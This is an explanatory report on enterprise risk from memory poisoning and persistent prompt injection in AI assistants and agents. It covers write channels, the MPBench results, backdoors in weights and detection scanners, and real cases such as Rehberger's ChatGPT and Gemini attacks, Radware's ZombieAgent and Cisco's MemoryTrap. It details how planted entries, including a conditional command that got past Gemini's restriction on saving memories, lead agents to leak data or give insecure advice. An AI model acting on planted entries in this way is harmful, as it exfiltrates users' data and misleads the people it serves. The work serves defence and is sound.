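# Enterprise Risk Assessment for Attacks That Persist Across Sessions in AI Systems

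## What do AI systems keep between sessions, and why does it matter for security?

Many AI assistants and agents (assistants that also take actions, such as editing files or sending email) keep information after a conversation ends and use it in the next one. For example, an assistant may save how a customer prefers to be contacted, and a coding agent may save the commands that build a program. If an attacker gets something false or harmful into this saved information, it can affect the system's work days or weeks later, even after the web page or email that carried it is gone. To assess this risk, an organisation has to find out where its AI systems keep information, what can add to it, and how much harm a bad entry could do.

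### Sessions and context windows

These systems are built on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. Training stores some knowledge in a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls this parametric memory. Any other information the model uses must be in its context window, the text it can process at one time, which includes its instructions, the user's request, any documents and the conversation so far. Anthropic compares the window to working memory. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so anything a user tells the model during a conversation is available to it only in the context window.

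A session is one conversation or task run. It starts with a fresh context window and ends when the system discards that window. Even within a session, the model carries nothing over from one message to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer's application by default resends the full conversation with every request. The exchange feels continuous to the user because the application keeps resending a growing transcript, and the model starts afresh once the application stops. Anthropic is testing a feature that holds the conversation on its own servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

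A persistent store is anything that outlives a session and can shape a later one. Software saves some text and later puts it into the context window of a new session. In an example from Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a user asks for help answering a customer-service ticket. The model first requests a list of the files in its memory directory, and the deploying company's application returns a list containing a file of customer-service guidelines and another of refund policies. The model requests the guidelines, the application supplies them, and the model offers to write a reply that follows them. The application carries out each request on storage that the company controls, so the model never accesses the storage directly.

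Two details of this example matter for security. First, the guidelines enter the model's context window as text, alongside the user's request. Second, the model reads its memory routinely. When a developer turns on the tool, Anthropic's software automatically adds an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else.

### Kinds of persistent store

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's long-term memory into factual memory (what is true of the user or the environment), experience memory (past actions and their results) and procedural memory (reusable instructions for doing a task). Attacks can also persist in parts of an enterprise deployment that few people would call memory, such as document collections and start-up files.

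The most familiar kind of information that AI systems keep between sessions is saved facts about users. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a name, a favourite colour and dietary preferences as typical entries in ChatGPT. OpenAI cautions that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. In a workplace, a group may share the saved facts. Claude Tag, an Anthropic assistant that works in a company's chat channels, keeps its memory by channel. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that anyone in a channel can add to or change that channel's memory. What the assistant saves in one public channel is available in the others, so a decision from the data-engineering channel can turn up in an answer to the analytics team. In a private channel, the assistant can read this shared memory but saves to that channel's own store. One wrong entry in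 a public channel can therefore reach people who never saw the conversation it came from.

Summaries of past work condense many conversations or one long one. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, ChatGPT uses a background process to build its memory from a user's chat history and updates that memory over time. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed after the trip to say that the user went. Agents also produce summaries when a conversation nears the limit of the context window. Software can then replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary is kept only in the conversation, it disappears when the conversation does. Dash and colleagues describe agents that instead write the summary to long-term memory, either when the window fills up or when the session closes.

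An agent can use a record of past tasks to see what it has already done. For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the agent create a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session. In each later session, the agent reads these files at the start and updates the log before the end. Agents may also record how a task went so they can repeat what worked and avoid what failed.

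Skill files store procedures, such as the steps for releasing a new version of a program. A person can write one, but some agents write their own. Dash and colleagues studied Hermes, an agent that can turn a task it has just completed into a skill for later use. They rate procedural memory as a higher-impact target than other types of memory because a skill directly governs what the agent does, whereas a saved fact only informs its reasoning.

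Models draw on searchable document collections through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a request and adds them to the context window before the model answers. In a common design, the software splits the documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the question. OpenAI lists this kind of semantic search among the ways an assistant can fetch company data, and mentions Zendesk, where many companies keep customer-support data, and Confluence, where they keep internal process documents. An assistant for support staff might search both. Much of what it retrieves will then come from people who have never used the assistant, including members of the public who wrote some of the support tickets.

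Configuration files load and hooks run automatically. At the start of every session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads in full any files named CLAUDE.md in the folder where the developer starts it and in the folders above (Anthropic, *How Claude remembers your project*). These files contain standing instructions in plain text, such as build commands and coding conventions. A developer can keep a private one, a team can share one through its source-code repository, and an IT department can install one that applies to everyone on a machine. A hook is a script that runs at a set point in the agent's work, such as just before it uses a tool. Companies can use hooks as a safeguard because a hook can block an action regardless of what the model generates, but a hook becomes a serious problem if an attacker changes it.

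### Who does the writing

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs for storing information about users. In the first, the model that answers the user also writes to the store by calling a memory tool during the conversation. The paper gives ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. In the second, only a separate memory manager, such as the Mem0 software, writes to the store. It observes the conversation and selects what to keep.

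Memory tools and managers differ partly in timing. A memory tool call happens during the session, where a safeguard can in principle inspect and stop it. A manager may run later as a separate process, and Pulipaka and colleagues point out that by then it has already taken in any harmful content, so a defence cannot act in real time. The conversation transcript may also contain no sign that anything was saved, which matters to investigators.

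Real products mix the designs. ChatGPT's original saved memories fit the first, since the model wrote them during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. The newer background process needs no such cue and works across many chats, much as a memory manager does. In Claude Code, people write the CLAUDE.md files while the model keeps its own notes. These notes are on by default, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them load into every session. A developer can also have Claude Code draft a CLAUDE.md file from the repository's contents, so a file that looks like a colleague's work may be mostly written by a model. For a security team, each write channel, meaning each route by which content enters a store, therefore matters much more than the product's name.

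### From prompt injection to memory poisoning

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content an AI system reads, such as a web page or email, and the system treats them as if they came from its user. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to summarise a supplier's web page that contains unnoticed instructions to do something else as well. Dash and colleagues attribute this weakness to the fact that models receive everything in the context window as one flat sequence, with no structural boundary between instructions and data, and cannot reliably identify the source of a passage.

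An ordinary injection stops influencing the system when the session ends and its context window is cleared, though the damage, such as a leaked file, may last. To affect the next session, the attacker needs the system to read the hidden text again. A stored injection, as Dash and colleagues put it, "requires only one successful write". If the hidden text leads the system to save something, later sessions load the saved entry from the organisation's own store, and the attacker does not need to act again.

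Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content written to a persistent store so that it influences later sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues illustrate it with two invented cases. In the milder one, a marketing page causes an assistant to save a preference for a brand of drink that the user never expressed, and later shopping advice leans towards that brand. In the other, the assistant saves a false note that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular outside address, and data later leaves the company during what looks like normal work. The brand preference contains no command and reads like any other fact about a customer, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions is unlikely to flag it.

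The attacker needs to write the malicious entry only once, but a later session still has to retrieve it and the system still has to act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues count an attack as successful only when all three steps happen. An entry about drinks, for example, does no harm in a conversation about tax. Persistence gives the attacker repeated chances at retrieval and action after a single successful write.

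The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, includes this problem in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning". Tenable (2025), a security company, dates the list to December 2025 and credits it to more than 100 industry experts. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, argues that companies wrongly regard memory files, hooks and local configuration as mere conveniences, when an agent trusts them as part of its working environment. Its example is MemoryTrap, a weakness that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. A developer took the routine steps of copying a code repository and approving the installation of a software package, and harmful content spread from that project into the agent's memory and global hooks, where it could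 affect other projects and survive a restart. Anthropic has since changed how Claude Code loads user memories, which reduced the risk from the specific route Cisco reported.

### Risk assessment, audit, control and attestation

Organisations deal with threats like this one through procedures whose names people often use loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines these terms in its glossary. Its *risk assessment* entry describes the work of identifying, estimating and prioritising the risks of operating a system, taking into account threats, weaknesses, and the protections, or controls, that an organisation has or plans to have. Its *security control* entry defines a control as a safeguard or countermeasure for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. For an auditor, a control is a safeguard or procedure whose existence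 and operation someone can check.

That checking is the business of a security audit: an independent review of a system's records and activities, according to NIST's *security audit* entry, to judge whether the controls are adequate and whether people follow the organisation's policies. An audit can be internal or external. An attestation is a statement that follows such a review. In NIST's *attestation* entry it declares that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. (In hardware security the same word refers to a digitally signed set of measurements from a device, which is a different matter.)

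The attestation that business customers see most often is the SOC 2 report, which covers a company that provides services to others. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans hosted by the US Department of Labor, lists the parts of the fuller version, called type 2. Management describes the system and asserts in writing that its controls were well designed and worked throughout a stated period. An outside auditor then gives an opinion on those assertions and describes the supporting tests and their results. A type 1 report refers to a single date instead. Neither type is a warranty, because the assurance in an attestation does not by itself carry any contractual or legal guarantee (Electropedia, *attestation*, 2013).

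If a company's support assistant keeps a shared memory, staff conducting a risk assessment would estimate how likely a customer's ticket is to plant a false refund rule there, and what that would cost. They might then adopt a control, such as requiring a supervisor to approve every new entry. An auditor would later check the records of new entries for these approvals, and the company's clients would receive an attestation that the approvals were in order. Both the audit and the attestation depend on existing written requirements. If none covers the assistant's memory, the company can pass the audit without anyone examining that memory. The company can first raise the issue in the risk assessment.

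## How does an attack planted in one session take effect in a later one?

A delayed attack has three stages: write, retrieval and use. The attacker causes the system to store an item, called a planted entry, and weeks may pass before the system uses it. Suppose an employee in an accounts department asks an assistant to summarise an email. The email includes a false passing remark that she likes invoices to go to a certain outside address, and the assistant saves this as her preference. Two weeks later she asks it to send out the month's invoices. It retrieves the saved preference and sends them to that address.

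### Write, retrieval and use

Pulipaka and colleagues put the sequence into two lines of notation. The first describes the session in which the assistant reads the email:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the store before the session. U is the user's input, made up of a request, q, and any material that comes with it, d. W is the writing mechanism, which may be a memory tool that the model calls or a separate memory manager. W takes U and M and produces new entries, or none. The union sign ∪ adds those entries to M, giving the updated store, M'. In the example, q is the request for a summary, d is the email, and W(U, M) contains the false preference. The notation is slightly simplified, because a union can only add entries, while some products also rewrite old ones.

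The second line describes the later session:

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

U' is the new input, here the request to send the invoices. R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects entries from M' for that request. G is the language model, which generates the answer y from the request and the selected entries. With an agent, y can be an action such as sending a message. The email affects y only through M', so deleting the email or blocking its sender after the write does not change y.

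The attacker controls only d. Pulipaka and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the model's weights, the store, the later conversation or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), which studies email as the route into personal agents, also assumes that the attacker gets no feedback from the agent before the attack succeeds. For the attack to work, W must produce the planted entry, R must select it, and the entry must then shape y. Any of these steps can fail, because the employee may never mention invoices again, R may select other entries, or the employee may type the correct address herself.

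That last possibility matters because stored text has the most influence where a request leaves something out. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps its memory in editable text files. They stored a harmless convention in memory, a request to add a short risk review to documents, and gave the agent 30 office tasks that did not call for one. The agent added the review in 14 tasks, and in none without the entry. The number fell to zero when the user's instruction explicitly overrode the convention, and to four when the memory also held a general policy against unrequested additions. A request to "send the invoices" has no explicit instruction about the address, so the planted entry supplies it.

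The user may not notice the attack either. Ma and colleagues also planted routing rules that added an extra recipient to later messages. With such a rule, the invoices still reach the right customer and the task succeeds by any ordinary measure, but the extra recipient also gets a copy.

### Four write channels

The false preference could enter the store in several ways. Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what starts the write and what determines its content.

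| Write channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that directs the agent to save something | The instruction itself | The email contains a direction to remember the address |
| Standing write policy | Any content that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt, such as saving useful information | The model's judgement of what fits the rule | The email mentions the address as a routine fact, and the model saves it |
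| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | The saved summary of the morning's work includes the address |
| Finished task to skill | A feature of the work just done, such as a new workflow, a recovered error or a user's correction | The agent's judgement that the steps are reusable | The agent sends one batch to the address and saves the steps as its invoicing procedure |

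Dash and colleagues call the first channel a direct write, because the agent follows instructions in the text about what to store. The other three are inferred writes, in which the model works out what to keep. A rule against following memory commands in outside content blocks the direct channel but not the inferred ones, which need no command.

The channel depends on how the entry came to be written, whatever kind of entry it is. If the employee asks the agent to turn a task into a skill, that is an explicit instruction. The fourth channel covers cases where the agent decides on its own to write a procedure for what it has just done.

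### Nine structural weaknesses

Dash and colleagues attribute the exposure of these channels to nine weaknesses in models, prompts and the systems around them. The two weaknesses in models also make prompt injection possible in general. Models do not separate instructions from data, so a line in an email can work as a command to save something. They also cannot reliably identify sources, so they treat a plain statement in the email much like the employee's own words.

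The prompts developers write add two more weaknesses. First, write policies are often vague. The version of OpenClaw examined asks the model to keep relevant or important information, so the model has to decide what qualifies, and a false billing address looks relevant when the user handles invoices. Second, compaction prompts usually do not require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so a summary can mix the email's claims with the user's decisions and omit the source of each.

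The remaining five belong to system design:

- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and its arrival in the store.
- User messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and old memories all share one context window, so any of them can influence a write.
- Outside text counts towards the limit that sets off compaction, which gives an attacker some influence over when it happens.
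- New skills enter procedural memory without inspection.
- An agent that revises its own skills treats every run without an error as confirmation, and later steps can come to depend on a planted one.

The last of these can make a bad entry harder to remove over time. If the invoicing skill includes the outside address, each batch sent without an error message counts as evidence that the procedure works. A company that deploys someone else's model can do little about the two model weaknesses, but it or its supplier can change the other seven, which are design choices.

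### Why an ordinary fact is harder to spot than a command

Dash and colleagues build six classes of attack that exploit these weaknesses and sort them by signal strength, meaning whether the text contains a pattern a classifier could detect. Strong-signal attacks include explicit commands to save something and commands to act once a condition is met. Weak-signal attacks include invented facts that fit the write policy, invented records of past successes, and extra steps added to a task that the agent will turn into a skill.

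A command to an AI system is out of place in a supplier's email, but a false statement about where to send invoices looks just like the true ones that accounts departments routinely receive. To catch it, a safeguard would have to check the statement against the company's real billing arrangements or flag that a supplier is not a reliable source for an employee's preferences. Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection detectors, and all four caught a smaller share of weak-signal attacks than of strong-signal ones.

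The attacker may not need to write for an AI reader. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary misinformation in social posts could pass into an OpenClaw agent's long-term memory and shape its later advice. One consequence, which the paper calls source laundering, is that the agent loses track of where the claim came from and later presents it as its own knowledge, which makes the user more likely to trust it.

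### What MPBench measured

To test the six classes, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. Five classes have 600 cases each and the skill class has 240. The cases cover seven kinds of work, including email, calendars, web browsing and running scripts. In each case, the agent carries out a task involving outside content that contains the attack text. After the session, a second language model compares the agent's store with the entry the attacker wanted, counting a paraphrase as a match. The agent then receives a related question in a new session, and a judge model checks whether its response follows the planted entry.

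They ran the cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with default settings. Both used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so differences between the agents come mainly from the software around the model. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a write and, of those, the share that influenced the later session.

| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence, given a write | Hermes: written | Hermes: later influence, given a write |
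|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Invented fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Invented past success | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Planted step in a skill | Weak | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
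| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

OpenClaw did not support the skill channel, so its averages cover five classes and those of Hermes cover six. On the five shared classes, Hermes averages 68.3% for writes and 65.3% for later influence, so the extra class hardly affects the comparison. Multiplying the two rates class by class gives the end-to-end success rate, the share of attempts in which write, retrieval and use all happen. Over the shared classes, this rate is about 5% on OpenClaw and 44% on Hermes. The agents differ by a factor of two at the write stage and by a factor of more than eight end to end.

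Dash and colleagues attribute the write gap to Hermes's more permissive rule about what to keep. The rule matters most for weak-signal attacks, which depend on the model judging a claim worth saving. The clearest example is invented facts, with 8.33% written on OpenClaw and 64.50% on Hermes. Dash and colleagues also point to a compaction threshold of 2,200 characters in Hermes, which adversarial text reaches easily. *Persistent Memory*, the documentation from Hermes's developer, Nous Research, gives 2,200 characters as the size limit of the file that holds the agent's notes.

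They attribute the second gap to automatic loading. Hermes places its memory files in the system prompt as a fixed snapshot when a session starts, so a planted entry is present whatever the user asks. In the notation, R returns the whole store. They say OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent decides to call a search tool, but this is probably too simple. OpenClaw's documentation describes a compact file, MEMORY.md, whose contents should be available at the start of a session, and leaves only the detailed daily notes to search. Zhang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues also describe memory files that load at start-up. The explanation fits an entry in the daily notes well, but an entry in MEMORY.md should behave much more as it would in Hermes.

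The signal labels are also less predictive than they seem. On OpenClaw, invented past successes reached the store more often than explicit commands. Repetition is labeled a strong signal, even though some of its test cases blend the repeated claim into a document's natural prose. A risk assessment should not assume that the attacks a filter can detect are also the most likely to work.

Dash and colleagues state two main limits. The first is that they used a single model, and others may behave differently. The second is that, for email, Slack and web browsing, the attack text arrived as a labelled block beside the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted, rather than through the tools a deployed agent would use. They also left out memory stores shared by several users, so the results do not cover the channel-wide memory that some workplace assistants keep. Because the follow-up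 question always concerned the subject of the planted entry, the rates for later influence apply only to sessions in which that subject comes up.

### What makes an attack wait

Dormancy, the time between the write and the first harmful use, usually ends when someone raises the planted entry's subject, so the attack needs no timer. Many retrieval mechanisms select entries by similarity of meaning, so a note about invoices usually isn't retrieved until someone mentions invoices. In the agent tests of Pulipaka and colleagues, a memory manager retrieved planted entries for 94–98% of related requests and 13–18% of unrelated ones. Where software loads the whole store every time, the subject still affects whether the model uses the entry.

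An attacker can choose a valuable subject as the trigger. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), an entry planted by email does nothing until the user discusses finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity, then leads the agent to send the user's personal information to the attacker. Users disclose the most in these conversations. A test that plants an entry and follows up with small talk would miss the attack.

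Other attacks depend on a condition. In MPBench's conditional class, the hidden text instructs the agent to save something once the user gives a routine reply such as "yes". This delays only the write, not the later use, and the delay may last just one turn of the conversation. It still seems to help the attacker. On OpenClaw, conditional instructions led to a save in 67.89% of attempts, compared with 18.25% for immediate commands. Perhaps the save looks more legitimate when it follows the user's own message. An investigator would then find a record in which the user appears to have agreed to something.

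An attack can also enter during a scheduled run, when no one is watching. OpenClaw and related agents have a "heartbeat", a periodic run in which the agent checks an inbox or news feed without a request from the user. Zhang and colleagues tested the January 24, 2026 version and found that by default the heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's conversation, while the chat window hides its prompts and tool calls. The user sees nothing unless the agent finds something urgent. The misleading email can therefore enter the shared context, and later the long-term store, before the employee has opened it. A fix proposed in February 2026 would remove uneventful heartbeat turns from the transcript but keep the shared session. In both *ZoneClaw* and *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, the harmful write can follow either a user's request or a scheduled check.

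The later session can also be a scheduled task. If the company has its agent send invoices automatically on the first of each month, the agent could retrieve the planted content and act on it with nobody present, and the date of the first loss would be little help in working out when the content was planted.

### Backdoors in model weights

Harmful behaviour can also lie dormant in the model itself. A backdoor is a hidden response that a model has learned in training and shows only when a trigger appears in its input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a conditional rule:

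p(y|x) = p_t(y|x) if the input x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y|x) otherwise

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model produces output y from input x, p_b is its baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. An attacker might upload a backdoored model to a public repository, or place poisoned documents on the web where a developer will collect them as training data. The trigger can be a phrase or something more ordinary, such as the date. In *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoored agent makes a hidden tool call that sends out credentials when the system date falls in 2026, but its reply to the user is the same whether or not the backdoor is triggered.

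This route bypasses the organisation's persistent stores, so emptying the assistant's memory, which would remove a planted entry, leaves a backdoor intact. Every company that uses the same weights has the same backdoor. Further training does not reliably remove it either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to difficult inputs, made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that more specialised methods have done better on test models.

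Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or its effect. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects its output under 510 different generation settings. Fragments of the poisoned training data often appear.
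2. It finds strings that recur in this output and treats them as candidate triggers.
3. It scores each candidate by its effect inside the model. A real trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output less varied, and push it away from the model's normal answer.
4. It adds the best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

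The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour. It found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial systems. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence, and notes that it needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs.

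Triggers are harder to recover when they are topics rather than phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 freely generated samples, one was related to the backdoor. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, address models that insert biased content whenever they perform a certain task, with no trigger phrase. Their method compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, finds the tasks on which the two differ most, and searches the answers for content that only the fine-tuned model keeps repeating. It worked across a range of settings on 216 poisoned models with few false alarms, but the auditor needs access to the original model and a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one.

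Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, released about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors and found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. Trying candidate strings and ranking them by effect recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the list of about 24,000 candidates included the right answer, which a real auditor couldn't count on. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. When the attacker trained the backdoor to evade this check, the method recovered neither of the two triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

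A company that rents a proprietary model through an API cannot run either Microsoft's scanner or Khilar's check, since both need the weights. It has to ask the provider what testing the model has had.

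## What has been seen in real products and real use?

Businesses have tried to plant entries in the memory of other people's AI assistants, and security researchers have repeatedly done it in commercially available products. No published case identifies a person or company that lost money or data as a result.

The evidence comes in three grades. The first is attempts found in the wild against real users, which are evidence of what people try. The second is attacks that researchers made work on shipping products as sold, using their own accounts or machines, usually followed by a change from the vendor. The third is demonstrations under favourable settings, where researchers built or configured the target themselves and left out some of the protections a real deployment might have. The second and third grades are evidence of what could work if someone tried it.

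### Promotional entries in the wild

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also include an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The assistant receives this instruction when the user clicks the button. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

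Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that make such a button easy to add to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

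The attempts targeted the saved memories of several assistants through the explicit-instruction channel. Unusually, the text arrived as the user's own message rather than in a page or email. Microsoft lists separating user instructions from outside content among the safeguards in its assistant, Copilot. That safeguard may not help here, because the assistant receives the instruction as part of the user's message.

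Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many entries were saved to memory, how long they stayed there or whether they affected the advice anyone later received. Its researchers demonstrated a complete write using a made-up website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in Copilot. Microsoft describes filters for known injection patterns, continuous monitoring, and settings that let users see and delete what Copilot has saved, but it does not attribute the difference to any single change.

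The harm in Microsoft's account is hypothetical. In its main example, a finance chief clicks one of these buttons and weeks later asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company that planted the entry, and the business signs a contract worth millions. A real case like this would be hard to recognise, because a poor choice of supplier does not look like a security incident.

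Microsoft also published searches that security teams can run on their email and chat records to find links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". Every prompt in Microsoft's sample contained such wording, so the searches suit the practice as of February 2026, but they would miss a prompt phrased as an ordinary fact.

### TrapDoor and the package route

Attackers also already use software packages as a route. The Hacker News (2026), drawing on the security company Socket, describes a campaign called TrapDoor that placed more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, in three public code repositories. The earliest activity dates from 22 May 2026. The campaign targeted cryptocurrency and AI developers, and Socket says it sought developer secrets, cryptocurrency wallets, access keys, cloud credentials, browser data and environment variables (settings that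 often contain passwords).

That list concerns theft and does not establish that TrapDoor wrote to any agent's memory or configuration, so on this evidence the campaign is not a confirmed case of memory poisoning. It still matters for the risk because code that runs during installation can change any file the developer can, including the files that a coding agent loads at start-up. A company whose developers installed one of these packages should check those files as well as replace the stolen credentials.

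### Weaknesses in shipping products

Security researcher Johann Rehberger made the early findings on commercial assistants and published them on his blog, Embrace The Red. He planted memories in ChatGPT (*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*) and then in Google's Gemini (*Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*). In 2025, after OpenAI had added connections to outside services such as Gmail, the security company Radware also tested ChatGPT (*ZombieAgent*). Cisco tested Claude Code. All of them used their own accounts or machines, and none reports a victim.

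| Product and store | Reported by | Dates | Effect in the test | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for macOS, saved memories | Embrace The Red | Full attack reported June 2024, fix September 2024 | All later chats went to an outside server | OpenAI closed the leak, but websites could still plant memories |
| Gemini, saved memories | Embrace The Red | Reported December 2024 | False personal details appeared in later answers | Google rated likelihood and impact low, with no fix recorded |
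| ChatGPT with connected accounts, saved memories | Radware | Reported 26 September 2025, fix 16 December 2025 | ChatGPT leaked data before each answer, in new chats too | OpenAI fixed it, with no public detail in Radware's account |
| Claude Code, memory files and hooks | Cisco | Public by April 2026 | Insecure coding advice in every project, even after a restart | Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 |

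The two ChatGPT cases show how a fix can block one harmful use of a planted memory without preventing attackers from planting more. Rehberger first reported the planting of false memories in May 2024, and OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. A month later he showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT send the user's conversations to an outside server. OpenAI then blocked that route, but Rehberger noted that a website or document could still make ChatGPT save whatever its author wanted. A year later Radware planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory through a file that the user shared, and found a new way to send data out.

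Radware's attack needed the user to share the file only once. Its researchers also caused harm without leaking data, by altering the medical history that ChatGPT had stored, which led to harmful advice. The weakness stayed open for 81 days after the first report. Neither Rehberger nor Radware mentions any effort by OpenAI to find entries that attackers might have planted before the fixes. Rehberger advised users to review the memories ChatGPT had stored about them.

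Rehberger's Gemini attack used a conditional command, like those in MPBench. Google had restricted sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves memories, while Gemini was handling untrusted content. The condition got around this restriction because Gemini saved the false details only after the user's next reply, as though the user had asked it to. Google's low rating is partly understandable. Gemini showed a notice linking to the saved information whenever it saved something, so an attentive user could catch the attack. Rehberger argued that the effect on a single person could still be significant, and recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving a memory.

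### MemoryTrap and the change in Claude Code

MemoryTrap, Cisco's attack on Claude Code, reached further than the attacks on chat assistants because it changed files on the developer's machine. Once the developer approved the package installation, the installer's code rewrote the memory file of every project on the machine. It also changed a global hook that runs before each request and whose output goes straight into the model's context. It edited the developer's command-line settings too, so that if the developer turned off automatic memory, the next launch would turn it back on.

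Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a set phrase, and Claude complied each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. Claude recommended a source file that the developer would share with colleagues, advised against safer places outside the source code, and gave no warning. Cisco does not say how long the researchers left the entries in place, but nothing in the design would have made them expire.

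In the version Cisco tested, these memory files loaded into the system prompt, where the model treated them as high-authority rules. Version 2.1.50 removed user memories from the system prompt, and Cisco judges that this significantly reduces the weakness. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, goes further and describes MemoryTrap as remediated.

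Cisco's narrower wording is more accurate, because the change gives a planted entry less authority but does not prevent it from being written. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, so it deliberately allows any script running as that user to modify settings and memories. It also holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. This is a common position in software security, since a malicious script with the user's rights can already do great damage. But it makes enterprises responsible for protecting the agent's memory files and hooks.

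### Demonstrations under favourable settings

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a demonstration in October 2025 on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build their own agents. Unit 42 built a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read websites, with a separate memory for each user. When a session ends, Bedrock Agents uses a model to summarise the conversation and adds the summary to the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can set it to keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

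In Unit 42's scenario, an attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a malicious page. Hidden text on the page inserts the attacker's instructions into the assistant's saved summary without affecting the current conversation, so the assistant's reply looks normal. When the user returns several days later to book a trip, the assistant books it as usual but also sends the details to an outside server, using the same tool it uses to read websites.

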